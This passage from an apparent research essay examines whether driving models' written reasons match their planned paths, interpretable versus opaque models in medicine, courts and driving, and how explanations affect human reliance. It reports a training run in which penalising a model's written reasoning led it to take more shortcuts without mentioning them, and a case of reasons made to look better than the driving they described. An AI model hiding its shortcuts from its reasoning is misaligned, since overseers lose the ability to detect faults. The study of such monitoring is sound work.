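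Foutter and colleagues also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their planner recognised the hazard and responded because of it in 7.6% of the scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The difference, which they describe as a 1.6-fold improvement, is about five scenes against three and could easily be chance. Both models failed in more than 90% of the scenes.

A faithful model must pass all five checks, but an unfaithful one can pass them too if it works out its path some other way and writes a coherent explanation alongside. The only way to tell the two apart is to change the text and see whether the path changes.

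### Using a mismatch as an alarm

A written reason can be useful even if it doesn't influence the car's path. A smoke detector doesn't cause fires, but it is useful because smoke and fire tend to occur together. Yu and colleagues asked whether a mismatch between the reason and the path could serve as a similar warning while the car is driving.

Seven of the 26 mismatched plans in the sample were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A perfect detector of mismatches would have flagged seven of the nine unsafe plans and missed the two in which the model described a manoeuvre and then carried it out dangerously.

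The researchers built detectors for mismatches between a driving model's stated reason and its planned path by giving both to an AI model and asking whether they agreed. When the detectors had only the path's raw coordinates, they often mistook a bend in the road for a manoeuvre. Adding the lane's position helped every model the researchers tried. The best combination, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, found 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged four of the 74 matching plans.

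It worked less well as a safety alarm, because it caught all seven of the unsafe mismatches but also went off for 18 of the 91 safe plans. If that rate held on the road, a car making ten plans a second would get about two false alarms a second. Yu and colleagues chose their scenes for variety, so the real rate could be quite different, but a car could not brake at every alarm. Using a smaller model as the judge, they tried waiting for two alarms in a row, which raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88% but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%. For now the alarm seems better suited to flagging plans for engineers to review than to taking control of the car.

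Speed is another obstacle. One of the text-generating judges took 3.75 seconds per plan and another took 30, by which time the car would have finished the manoeuvre. A model that outputs only a verdict took about a tenth of a second, which is nearly fast enough, but it gave 38 false alarms instead of 18.

All of this assumes that the reason is sound. Yu and colleagues discarded 50 of their 150 reasons, mostly because the images did not support the text. Reasons for following another car were fairly dependable, but only 16 of 42 reasons for changing lanes were dependable. People sorted the reasons, and a car would need to do this automatically. NVIDIA has since released a newer model, Alpamayo 2 Super, which may do better or worse.

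Comparing successive reasons may also give warning that the path has shifted. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed the camera images of Alpamayo-R1 and found that the path moved 5.3 times as far when the reason changed as when it did not. This is only an association, since dense fog could alter both, but an association is enough for a warning. The method gives no warning when the path shifts but the reason stays the same.

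### What happens when training rewards good explanations

A mismatch can only serve as a warning if training hasn't taught the model to hide it. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that had this effect, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

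The closest evidence for driving models comes from NVIDIA's experiment with rewards, which supports the same conclusion. Rewarding only the reasons made them look better but match the driving less.

This should worry anyone drafting a rule that asks for convincing explanations. Suppose a regulator has reviewers grade a sample of a car's written reasons, and the car has the old fault of braking for crosswalk stripes. A reason that mentions stripes but no pedestrian would get a poor grade. The developer could find and fix the fault, but it would be cheaper to train the model on the grades until it stopped mentioning stripes. The car would still brake for them, and the engineers would lose their best clue to the fault.

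A rule could avoid this by grading what happens when someone changes the reason, using the software version on the road and scenes the developer did not choose. The developer should also disclose whether any training reward depended on the text. If the developer rewarded agreement between reason and path, as NVIDIA did, a high agreement score partly measures how well that training worked, so the regulator needs a different test of whether the reason is true.

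## Using an interpretable model instead: pneumonia, reoffending and rule-checked driving

Developers could avoid unfaithful explanations by using a model that people can read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2019. She argued that courts and hospitals should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, not opaque models with explanations attached.

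### Rudin's argument

If a post-hoc explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, it would be a readable model with the same outputs, and nobody would need the opaque one. Rudin concludes that every separate explanation must be wrong for some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one defendant in ten, and defendants cannot tell whether their own explanation is wrong.

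An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well and still get the reasons wrong. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Their model depended on race, and they accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin points out that COMPAS may not use race, because age and criminal history are correlated with race.

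Opaque scores also make ordinary mistakes harder to catch. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%. The score also doesn't account for the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects many judges don't know this.

These drawbacks might be acceptable if opaque models were much more accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that opaque models are necessarily more accurate, at least for structured data, where each column has a clear meaning such as age or income. She suggests that the law could forbid an opaque model for certain decisions when an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker rule would require companies to report how accurate an interpretable model would be.

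### The replies

Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, accept much of this but doubt that it holds in every field. For decades, researchers tried to design useful features by hand for image recognition and language. Deep networks that learned their own features then did far better. If a simple model could find the same patterns, somebody would probably have built one by now.

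They also argue that a decision tree becomes unreadable once it grows large enough, and that finding the best small tree can take an unreasonable amount of computing. They therefore add development time to the trade-off between accuracy and readability. A team with one month may have to choose between the two, but with two years it might get both.

Crook and colleagues also defend post-hoc explanations, because an incomplete explanation can still expose a fault. That helps an engineer, but not Rudin's defendant, who needs to know the reason for one decision and cannot run tests.

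Some philosophers reply that accuracy matters more than explanation. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, attributes this view to London and to Durán and Jongsma. Doctors prescribe drugs that nobody fully understands when there is good evidence that they work, and on this view hospitals should judge models the same way. Grote objects that a model's test score carries over to a new hospital less reliably than the result of a drug trial. Many models that diagnosed Covid-19 accurately from chest X-rays relied on text markers, image edges or the position of the patient's shoulders, which can all differ between hospitals.

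### Pneumonia: a true pattern that could have killed people

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. But the project also tested a rule-learning program, which found that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

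The pattern was in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. P(death | asthma) was therefore low. Admission decisions depend on the risk of death if doctors send the patient home, written P(death | asthma, do(send home)) in Pearl's notation, which was much higher. A hospital that used the first number to decide admissions would have sent home some of the patients who most needed intensive care.

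The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed removing. For instance, pregnant patients might also have received unusually aggressive treatment. They chose logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum, because anyone could find the weight on asthma and change it.

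Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, tried a more flexible readable model on one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients. Their model, GA2M, computes a score like this:

score = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age and cancer) + …

The software learns each f from the data as a curve, or as a heat map for a pair of features. The probability of death is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score). A patient at the average risk of about 10% has a score of −2.2. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which raises the score to at least −1.2 and the risk to at least about 23%.

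The model has 56 such terms, and a doctor can look through all of them. The asthma term lowered the predicted risk, as it had in the original 1990s project. An expert can set that term to zero or redraw it without changing the others. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, possibly for the same reason, and the researchers on the original project had noticed neither.

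Caruana and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They also tested the models on a much larger dataset, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Readable | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
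| Additive model without pairs | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

This comparison omits the 1990s neural networks, which had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia dataset. That margin would put them roughly level with GA2M. Using the readable model therefore reduced accuracy little or not at all on either task.

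The model was harder to read on the second task, where it had more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues sorted the terms for each patient and looked at the most important ones. A doctor can check one prediction that way, but is unlikely to check the whole model.

An engineer could also have found the asthma problem in a neural network with an intervention test, but only if someone had thought to check asthma. A readable model gives the full list of things to check, though an expert still has to recognise which are wrong.

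### Reoffending: three rules against 137 questions

Equivant, the company that owns COMPAS, keeps the calculation secret. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, the core version of COMPAS uses 137 questions, including whether a defendant's parents ever went to prison, and gives a risk score from 1 to 10.

Rudin and her collaborators compared it with a list of rules from CORELS, a program they developed. CORELS searches for the list that minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a small penalty for every rule. With a penalty of 0.005, it adds a rule only if the rule cuts errors by at least half a percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, it produced a list that predicts an arrest within two years for three groups:

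- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

The rule list predicts no arrest for everyone else. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), rule lists like this one were right 66.5% of the time on cases they had not been trained on. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Results varied by almost two points between test sets, so the two methods were about equally accurate.

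It is less clear what the tie proves about opaque models in general, because COMPAS is secret but not especially complicated. Rudin herself notes that experts designed it by hand and it would count as interpretable if Equivant published it. The comparison is good evidence that courts gain no accuracy from the secrecy, but it is not evidence about neural networks.

Both methods are also fairly inaccurate. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) used a sample in which 48% of defendants were rearrested, so predicting "no arrest" for everybody would be right 52% of the time. COMPAS was right 65% of the time and a simple logistic regression 68%. Members of the public, who saw five facts about each defendant and learned after each guess whether they were right, reached 64%.

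A readable rule list does not remove racial disparities. CORELS and COMPAS both wrongly predicted reoffending much more often for black defendants than for white ones. But unlike COMPAS, CORELS produces three rules that fit on one page, so a defence lawyer can see that age and prior offences produced the prediction and can argue about whether they should affect it.

### Why so many models tie

Suppose 100 defendants have the same age, record and charge, and police later rearrest 60 of them. A model that has only these facts must predict the same thing for all 100, so it can be right at most 60 times, whether it is a network with a billion weights or a three-line rule. Accuracy scores are also imprecise. With 1,000 test cases and an accuracy near 65%, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points, so a one-point gap between two models is weak evidence that one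 is more accurate.

The statistician Leo Breiman called this abundance of different but equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. He still thought that accuracy generally required complexity. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) argues that these two ideas conflict. Random outcomes make complicated models do worse on new cases, so analysts turn to simpler families of models, in which a larger share are about equally good. If most complex models have a simple counterpart that behaves almost identically, a large set of good models will probably include some simple ones.

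Crook and colleagues object that nobody has shown that the set of good models is large in every field, or that it must contain an interpretable one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests an easy way to check, which is to run several very different algorithms on the same data. If logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network all score about the same, a simple model is probably worth looking for.

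On tabular data, interpretable models often perform about as well as less readable ones. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets, including 24 real ones. On the real datasets, LightGBM, a leading program for boosted trees, had an average AUC of 0.909, and the explainable boosting machine, a readable model of the same kind as GA2M, had 0.908. Across all 40 datasets, two models that were more compact trailed the leaders by 0.6 to 1.4 points, which suggests that making a model compact can reduce its performance even where making it readable does not.

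Additive models, however, lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many features in combination, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026). In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those optimised for sparseness took significantly longer to train, which supports Crook and colleagues' point about time.

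Readable models have also performed as well as opaque ones in credit scoring. Rudin recounts that in 2001 Bruce Hoadley of Fair Isaac, the American credit-scoring company, told Breiman that a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman considered this an exception. In 2018, the company asked competition entrants to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered a readable model, which was as accurate as the opaque ones and won a prize.

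### Driving: a readable planner with learned perception

Rudin qualifies this argument for video. In the 2025 paper she separates noisy problems, such as predicting reoffending, from problems where the input determines the answer, such as identifying a chair in a photograph. Complex neural networks dominate on the second kind.

Driving involves both kinds of problem. A camera image is usually enough to tell whether a shape at the kerb is a pedestrian, but not whether she will step into the road. This suggests a modular system with a neural network for perception and perhaps an interpretable planner.

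Researchers have tested this idea mainly on nuPlan, a benchmark that gives the planner a perfect object list and a detailed map. In an open-loop test, they compare the planned path with the one a human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car, so its decisions affect the situations it faces next. A planner can score well in open-loop tests by relying on the car's own past motion because, as *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) explains, most recorded driving is straight.

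In 2023, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues introduced PDM-Closed, a planner made entirely of rules. It follows the centre of the lane, generates 15 candidate paths with different speeds and sideways offsets, simulates each one and picks the best. Surprisingly, it beat the learned planners of the time in closed-loop driving, partly because its formula for scoring paths closely resembled the benchmark's own.

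Learned planners have since caught up on ordinary scenes. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) collects published scores and adds planners that Look built from textbook methods. The scores below are out of 100 and come from simulations in which traffic reacts to the car.

| Planner | Type | Ordinary scenes | Hard scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 75.2 |
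| Look's best textbook planner | Rules | 90.4 | 79.3 |
| CaRL | Learned | 90.6 | Not reported |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 82.8 | 69.2 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Learned, with rules added | 92.9 | 82.0 |
| PLUTO | Learned, with rules added | 89.7 | 76.9 |

Adding rules to the Diffusion Planner raised its score by 10 points on ordinary scenes and almost 13 on hard ones. *Mosaic* (2026) reports the same pattern across several planners and concludes that hybrids are currently the most effective type of planner on nuPlan. Hybrids may not keep that lead, since *RAD-LAD* (2026) presents a newer rule-based planner that significantly outperforms PDM-Closed and recent hybrids.

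The hard scenes also put PDM-Closed at a disadvantage, because the people who compiled them chose scenes that it handles badly. The simulated traffic, however, may favour rule-based planners. In nuPlan, the other cars follow a simple formula for keeping their distance. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced them with cars that had learned to react more realistically, the scores of rule-based planners and a hybrid planner fell.

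A perfect object list is an optimistic assumption, so Look also tested his planners with imperfect perception. He used UniAD, an end-to-end model from 2023 that also outputs the objects, predicted movements and road areas it detects. He kept its perception and replaced only its learned planner, so any difference in the driving had to come from the planner. He ran the car in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images from recordings of real drives.

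Nine of his sixteen planners scored higher than UniAD's, and the other seven scored lower. The best scored 41.8 out of 100, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's. It first searches for a drivable path around stationary obstacles, then adjusts speed and steering to minimise penalties from a written list. In 80 scenarios where a stationary car blocked the way, UniAD's planner hit it 31 times and the textbook planner hit it 13 times.

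UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so Look can attribute those crashes to the learned planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of bad perception from those of bad planning. The textbook planner did no better than UniAD's when another car steered straight at it, because UniAD's predictions did not include the turn.

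This is decent evidence that a readable planner can beat a learned one, but UniAD is three years old. One newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, and others have scored up to 54.7 on different versions of the test. HUGSIM doesn't penalize using the oncoming lane, which might inflate the score of a planner that swerves around parked cars. All these results come from simulation, so they can't show which design is safer on a road.

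### A readable rule that checks an opaque planner

Developers can let a neural network propose a trajectory and use a short written rule to reject it if it is dangerous. Even a crude rule can help. Look cites an earlier simulator study, NeuroNCAP, in which a simple braking rule that used UniAD's detections scored higher than UniAD's own planner.

The best-known set of such rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS covers following distance, cutting in, right of way and limited visibility. For following another car, the smallest safe gap is:

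gap = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² ÷ 2b − v₂² ÷ 2B

Here v₁ is the speed of the automated car and v₂ the speed of the car in front. The automated car takes t seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at b or harder, while the car in front brakes at no more than B. The first two terms give the distance the automated car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

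Suppose both cars are doing 14 m/s, about 31 mph, with illustrative values of t = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The minimum gap is then 7 + 0.25 + 15² ÷ 8 − 14² ÷ 16 = 7 + 0.25 + 28.1 − 12.3, or about 23 metres. If the network proposes a trajectory that would bring the car within 20 metres of the one in front, the checker rejects it and slows the car.

The rule comes with a proof that if the gap is at least this large when the car in front starts to brake, and the automated car responds as the formula requires, it will not hit the car in front. This holds whatever the neural network proposes, so nobody has to understand the network to rely on the guarantee. When the checker brakes, its log also gives a faithful explanation: the gap was about to fall below 23 metres, and at 24 metres the checker would not have stepped in. The log does not explain the network's driving the rest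 of the time.

The proof depends on the numbers, though, and changing one of them at a time can alter the required gap a great deal.

| Change to the example | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 23 m |
| Automated car guarantees braking at 6 m/s² | 14 m |
| Automated car can brake at only 3 m/s² | 33 m |
| Response takes 1 second | 35 m |
| Car in front is doing 10 m/s | 29 m |
| Car in front is stationary | 35 m |

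If a developer promises that its car will brake harder, the car can follow the vehicle ahead much more closely. Traffic then flows more smoothly, since other drivers tend to cut into long gaps, but on a slippery road the car may be unable to brake that hard. A regulator can see the promised braking figure and dispute it, which is impossible when a tendency to leave short gaps is spread across a network's weights.

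The rule also depends on correct measurements. If the car in front is doing 10 m/s but the perception system measures 14, the checker will accept a gap of 23 metres when the safe gap is 29. In the worst case, the automated car would still be moving at √(2 × 4 × 6), or about 7 m/s (roughly 15 mph), when it hit the stopped car in front, even though the checker had applied the rule correctly.

The checker cannot enforce a safe distance from an object that perception misses. In San Francisco, the Cruise car's software was not tracking the woman underneath it, so a distance rule could not have been applied to her. If perception reports an obstacle that isn't there, the checker will brake for it, and the car behind may not stop in time. RSS guarantees only that the automated car will not cause certain kinds of crash itself, so others may still hit it.

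Giving the checker its own perception system, perhaps using radar and lidar instead of cameras, would make it less likely that the network and the checker miss the same object. But the safety case would then need evidence of how often both fail together.

### When the trade-off is real

Perception does involve a trade-off between performance and interpretability, because no known short list of rules finds pedestrians in video as well as a neural network does. Rudin has worked on networks that compare parts of an image with examples from their training data, and she reports that they are nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. Grote thinks that in medicine, building readable parts into a network is more feasible than replacing it with a simple model. These designs make perception easier to inspect, but the comparison still depends on features that a network has learned.

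For decisions based on a table of meaningful facts, people mostly assume that choosing an interpretable model means losing accuracy. The difference is usually small and sometimes favours the interpretable model, so a lender or court that wants to use an opaque model should have to show on its own data that the opaque model is more accurate.

Planning a car's path falls somewhere between the two. Rules alone do well, hybrids often do better, and the ranking changes with the simulator. A regulator could usefully apply Rudin's weaker proposal here by asking a developer to run a readable planner on its own system's perception output and report how both planners perform, as Look did with UniAD. If the learned planner is clearly better, the developer has a good reason to use it. The test works only if the network outputs a list of objects, so omitting that list makes it harder to find out whether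 the opaque planner was necessary.

Companies have commercial reasons to favour either interpretable or opaque models. Rudin observes that Equivant would struggle to charge courts for three rules that fit on an index card. Mobileye sells driving systems and benefits if regulators adopt its definition of safe driving. NVIDIA sells the chips that large driving networks need, and Tesla has promoted its end-to-end software as an advantage over rivals. Academics have a stake too, since Rudin helped to develop CORELS and Look built the planners he tested. But they published enough detail for others to repeat much of their work, whereas outsiders need a company's permission to test its robotaxi planner against a readable one.

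## What explanations do to the people who receive them

A true explanation can still fail to improve the reader's decisions. Researchers test whether an explanation helps by having people make the same kind of decision with and without it and scoring the results. One of the best-known such experiments involved hospital clinicians, who, like drivers supervising an automated vehicle, have to notice when a system that is usually right is wrong.

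### Heat maps and a biased model

American regulators hoped that explanations would help clinicians catch a model's mistakes. The Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations helped in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a study of 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

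The researchers asked each clinician to read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two cases came without AI, to give a baseline. Six came with a model's predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from a deliberately biased one. The ninth, according to MDedge, involved a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

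One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to estimate age, so its heat maps highlighted features such as low bone density rather than the lungs. A clinician who understood such a map would have had good reason to ignore the prediction.

| What the clinician saw | Change from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
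|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Ordinary model with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased model, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have helped somewhat or done slight harm, but they clearly did not restore all the lost accuracy.

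In the pneumonia example, the heat map pointed to the real fault, so the problem was how people read it. Jabbour concluded that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A doctor who sees a map coloured over the collarbones can tell that something is odd, but not that the model is estimating age.

The survey ended in January 2023, and all the explanations in it were heat maps. Many newer systems give written explanations, often with citations, and later trials have tested whether these work better.

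### Liking, trust, reliance and better decisions

Studies of explanations measure at least four different outcomes, and a good result on one says little about the others.

- **Liking** is how helpful or clear people find the explanation.
- **Trust** is how well they expect the system to perform.
- **Appropriate reliance** means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.
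- **Decision quality** is how often the final decision is correct.

What people say about explanations is easy to measure with a questionnaire, but it often differs from what they do. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes clinicians who said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway. In one survey covered by *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM heat maps highly for clarity and trust. In another study, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans, and AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it only to 88.5%, a further increase that could easily be due to chance.

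Appropriate reliance needs two numbers, because people can go wrong in two directions:

adoption of correct advice = cases where the person switched to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

resistance to wrong advice = cases where the person kept their own answer ÷ cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

Explanations can improve people's decisions overall while making them less likely to reject an AI's wrong advice. Take 100 invented cases in which a doctor working alone would get 70 right and the AI gets 85 right. Both are right in 60 cases, only the AI in 25, only the doctor in 10 and neither in 5. Suppose explanations make the doctor readier to agree with the AI, so that adoption (following the AI when only it is right) rises from 60% to 80% and resistance (keeping her own answer when only she is right) falls from 70% to 40%. She then gets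 84 cases right (60 + 20 + 4) instead of 82 (60 + 15 + 7).

Then the hospital starts seeing a different kind of patient, and the AI gets only 60 cases right. Both are now right in 50 cases, only the AI in 10, and only the doctor in 20.

| | Without explanations | With explanations | Always obeying the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of correct advice | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 70% | 40% | 0% |
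| Correct decisions, good AI | 82 | 84 | 85 |
| Correct decisions, worse AI | 70 | 66 | 60 |

When a trial uses only a good AI, people score best by following it blindly. If the trial also reports only accuracy, it can't show whether an explanation helped people think or stopped them from thinking. Jabbour and colleagues avoided this problem by including a model that was wrong in a predictable way.

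### Trials with written explanations and citations

The most detailed recent evidence comes from a dermatology study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). In it, 46 physicians each answered 16 questions, first alone. They then saw an answer from an AI system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own.

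Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the AI, and only one did worse. The physicians adopted correct advice 64.3% of the time and resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time. Both rates depended heavily on how they judged the citations.

| | Judged at least one citation supportive | Judged none supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

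It was sensible to take the citations seriously, because the AI was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of three physicians found a supportive source, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But this also makes wrong answers with convincing sources hard to catch, because they look like the right ones.

This is an association, though, not the result of an intervention. A physician already inclined to accept the AI's answer may have read its sources more generously. Everyone saw citations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the citations from the effect of the answer itself.

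Other trials did vary the explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice less often with explanations (37.7% of cases) than without them (40.0%), so the gain came from following correct advice more often. In a smaller experiment, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 33.67% of the time when the AI was wrong, both before and after they saw its explanation.

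Some evidence is more favorable to explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes a study that deliberately gave clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations. Explanations improved their combined score for accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. This is encouraging, but a combined score can also rise just because people agree more often, so it would be better to see the two parts separately.

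*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled results from 27 articles. Across comparisons with 7,706 participants, people given AI advice plus an explanation did only slightly better than people given the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. Haag also found no significant difference between feature attribution, counterfactual explanations and examples of similar cases. Changing the format therefore seems unlikely to help much, although averaging across very different tasks could hide a format that suits one of them.

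Who receives the explanation seems to matter more. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites work in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and gave experts no significant benefit. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments in which explanations made lay people defer more to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its mistakes.

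These findings are consistent because people who know less have more to gain by deferring to a good system and more to lose by deferring to a bad one. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment tested advice, not explanations, but it gives an idea of how much deference an explanation would have to overcome.

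### Passengers who hear the car's mistakes

Most robotaxi passengers have no expertise in driving software and few decisions to make, so researchers mainly measure how they feel. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024), an Oxford study, examined how much detail passengers should get when the detail might reveal errors. Its 39 participants each took three automated drives of about four minutes in a virtual-reality simulator, while a voice explained what the car was doing.

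The car drove correctly on all three drives, but the spoken explanations differed. On one drive the voice was vague, calling every bicycle, motorbike and car a "vehicle" and saying the car was stopping for a "traffic sign" when the light was red. On the other two it was specific, which exposed mistakes in what the car had detected. One of these drives had a single wrong explanation out of 22, in which the voice called a car a van. The other had 12 wrong explanations out of 24, including pedestrians described as cyclists and a green light described as switched off.

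The passengers rated each drive on seven-point scales and pressed a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and Jirotka (2025) give the average results in the published version.

| | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
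| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Frequent mistakes in the explanations made passengers markedly more anxious, even though the mistakes did not affect the driving. One passenger wanted to look at the buildings but felt they had to keep checking that the car was making the right decisions.

Passengers' feeling of safety was only 0.04 points lower on the vague drive than on the mostly accurate one, and the difference was not significant, although the paper's abstract concludes that vague explanations lowered it. Passengers wanted to take over significantly more on the half-wrong drive than on the vague one, but no other two drives differed clearly on this measure. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023), an earlier Oxford paper, suggests that errors are not the only reason passengers want to take over. Passengers who can follow the car's reasoning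 can also compare it with how they would have driven.

The anxiety wasn't justified in this simulator, because the researchers had made sure the errors were harmless. But mislabelling can matter, as it did in Tempe. A passenger who heard a car repeatedly mistake pedestrians for cyclists would have good reason to worry, but wouldn't know about the mistakes if the car announced only "road user". A company that judges explanations by passengers' comfort therefore has an incentive to make them vague.

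Timing drew fewer comments, mostly about the vague drive, where seven people complained about it. One wanted to hear the reason a few metres before the car stopped. In research covered by Tekkesinoglu and colleagues, people tended to agree that a near-crash needs explaining and cared less about explanations of ordinary driving. They also report that in Omeiza's earlier study of what 101 people needed from a car's explanations, "why not" explanations, such as why the car did not change lanes, improved understanding the most.

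These findings are useful for designing a pleasant ride, but they are weak evidence about safety. The 39 passengers were mainly students, university staff and volunteers from a recruitment site. Only two had been in an automated vehicle before, and none could take over the driving.

### A cone, a cyclist and a wrong guess

A safety driver, who supervises a test car, has to predict what the car will do in order to take over well. In September 2026, researchers from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional published a study in *Nature* of CW-Net, a method meant to help with this. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers insert a module into the middle of a neural planner. The module converts the planner's internal activity into concepts such as "close to cyclist", and the last part of the planner has to use those concepts to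 choose a path. The concepts displayed to the driver therefore feed into the decision, whereas a written reason may not.

Motional engineer Momchil Tomov, who co-wrote the study, describes a case from the road tests in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026). The car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The researchers removed the cone, but the car still stopped. According to the display, the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist.

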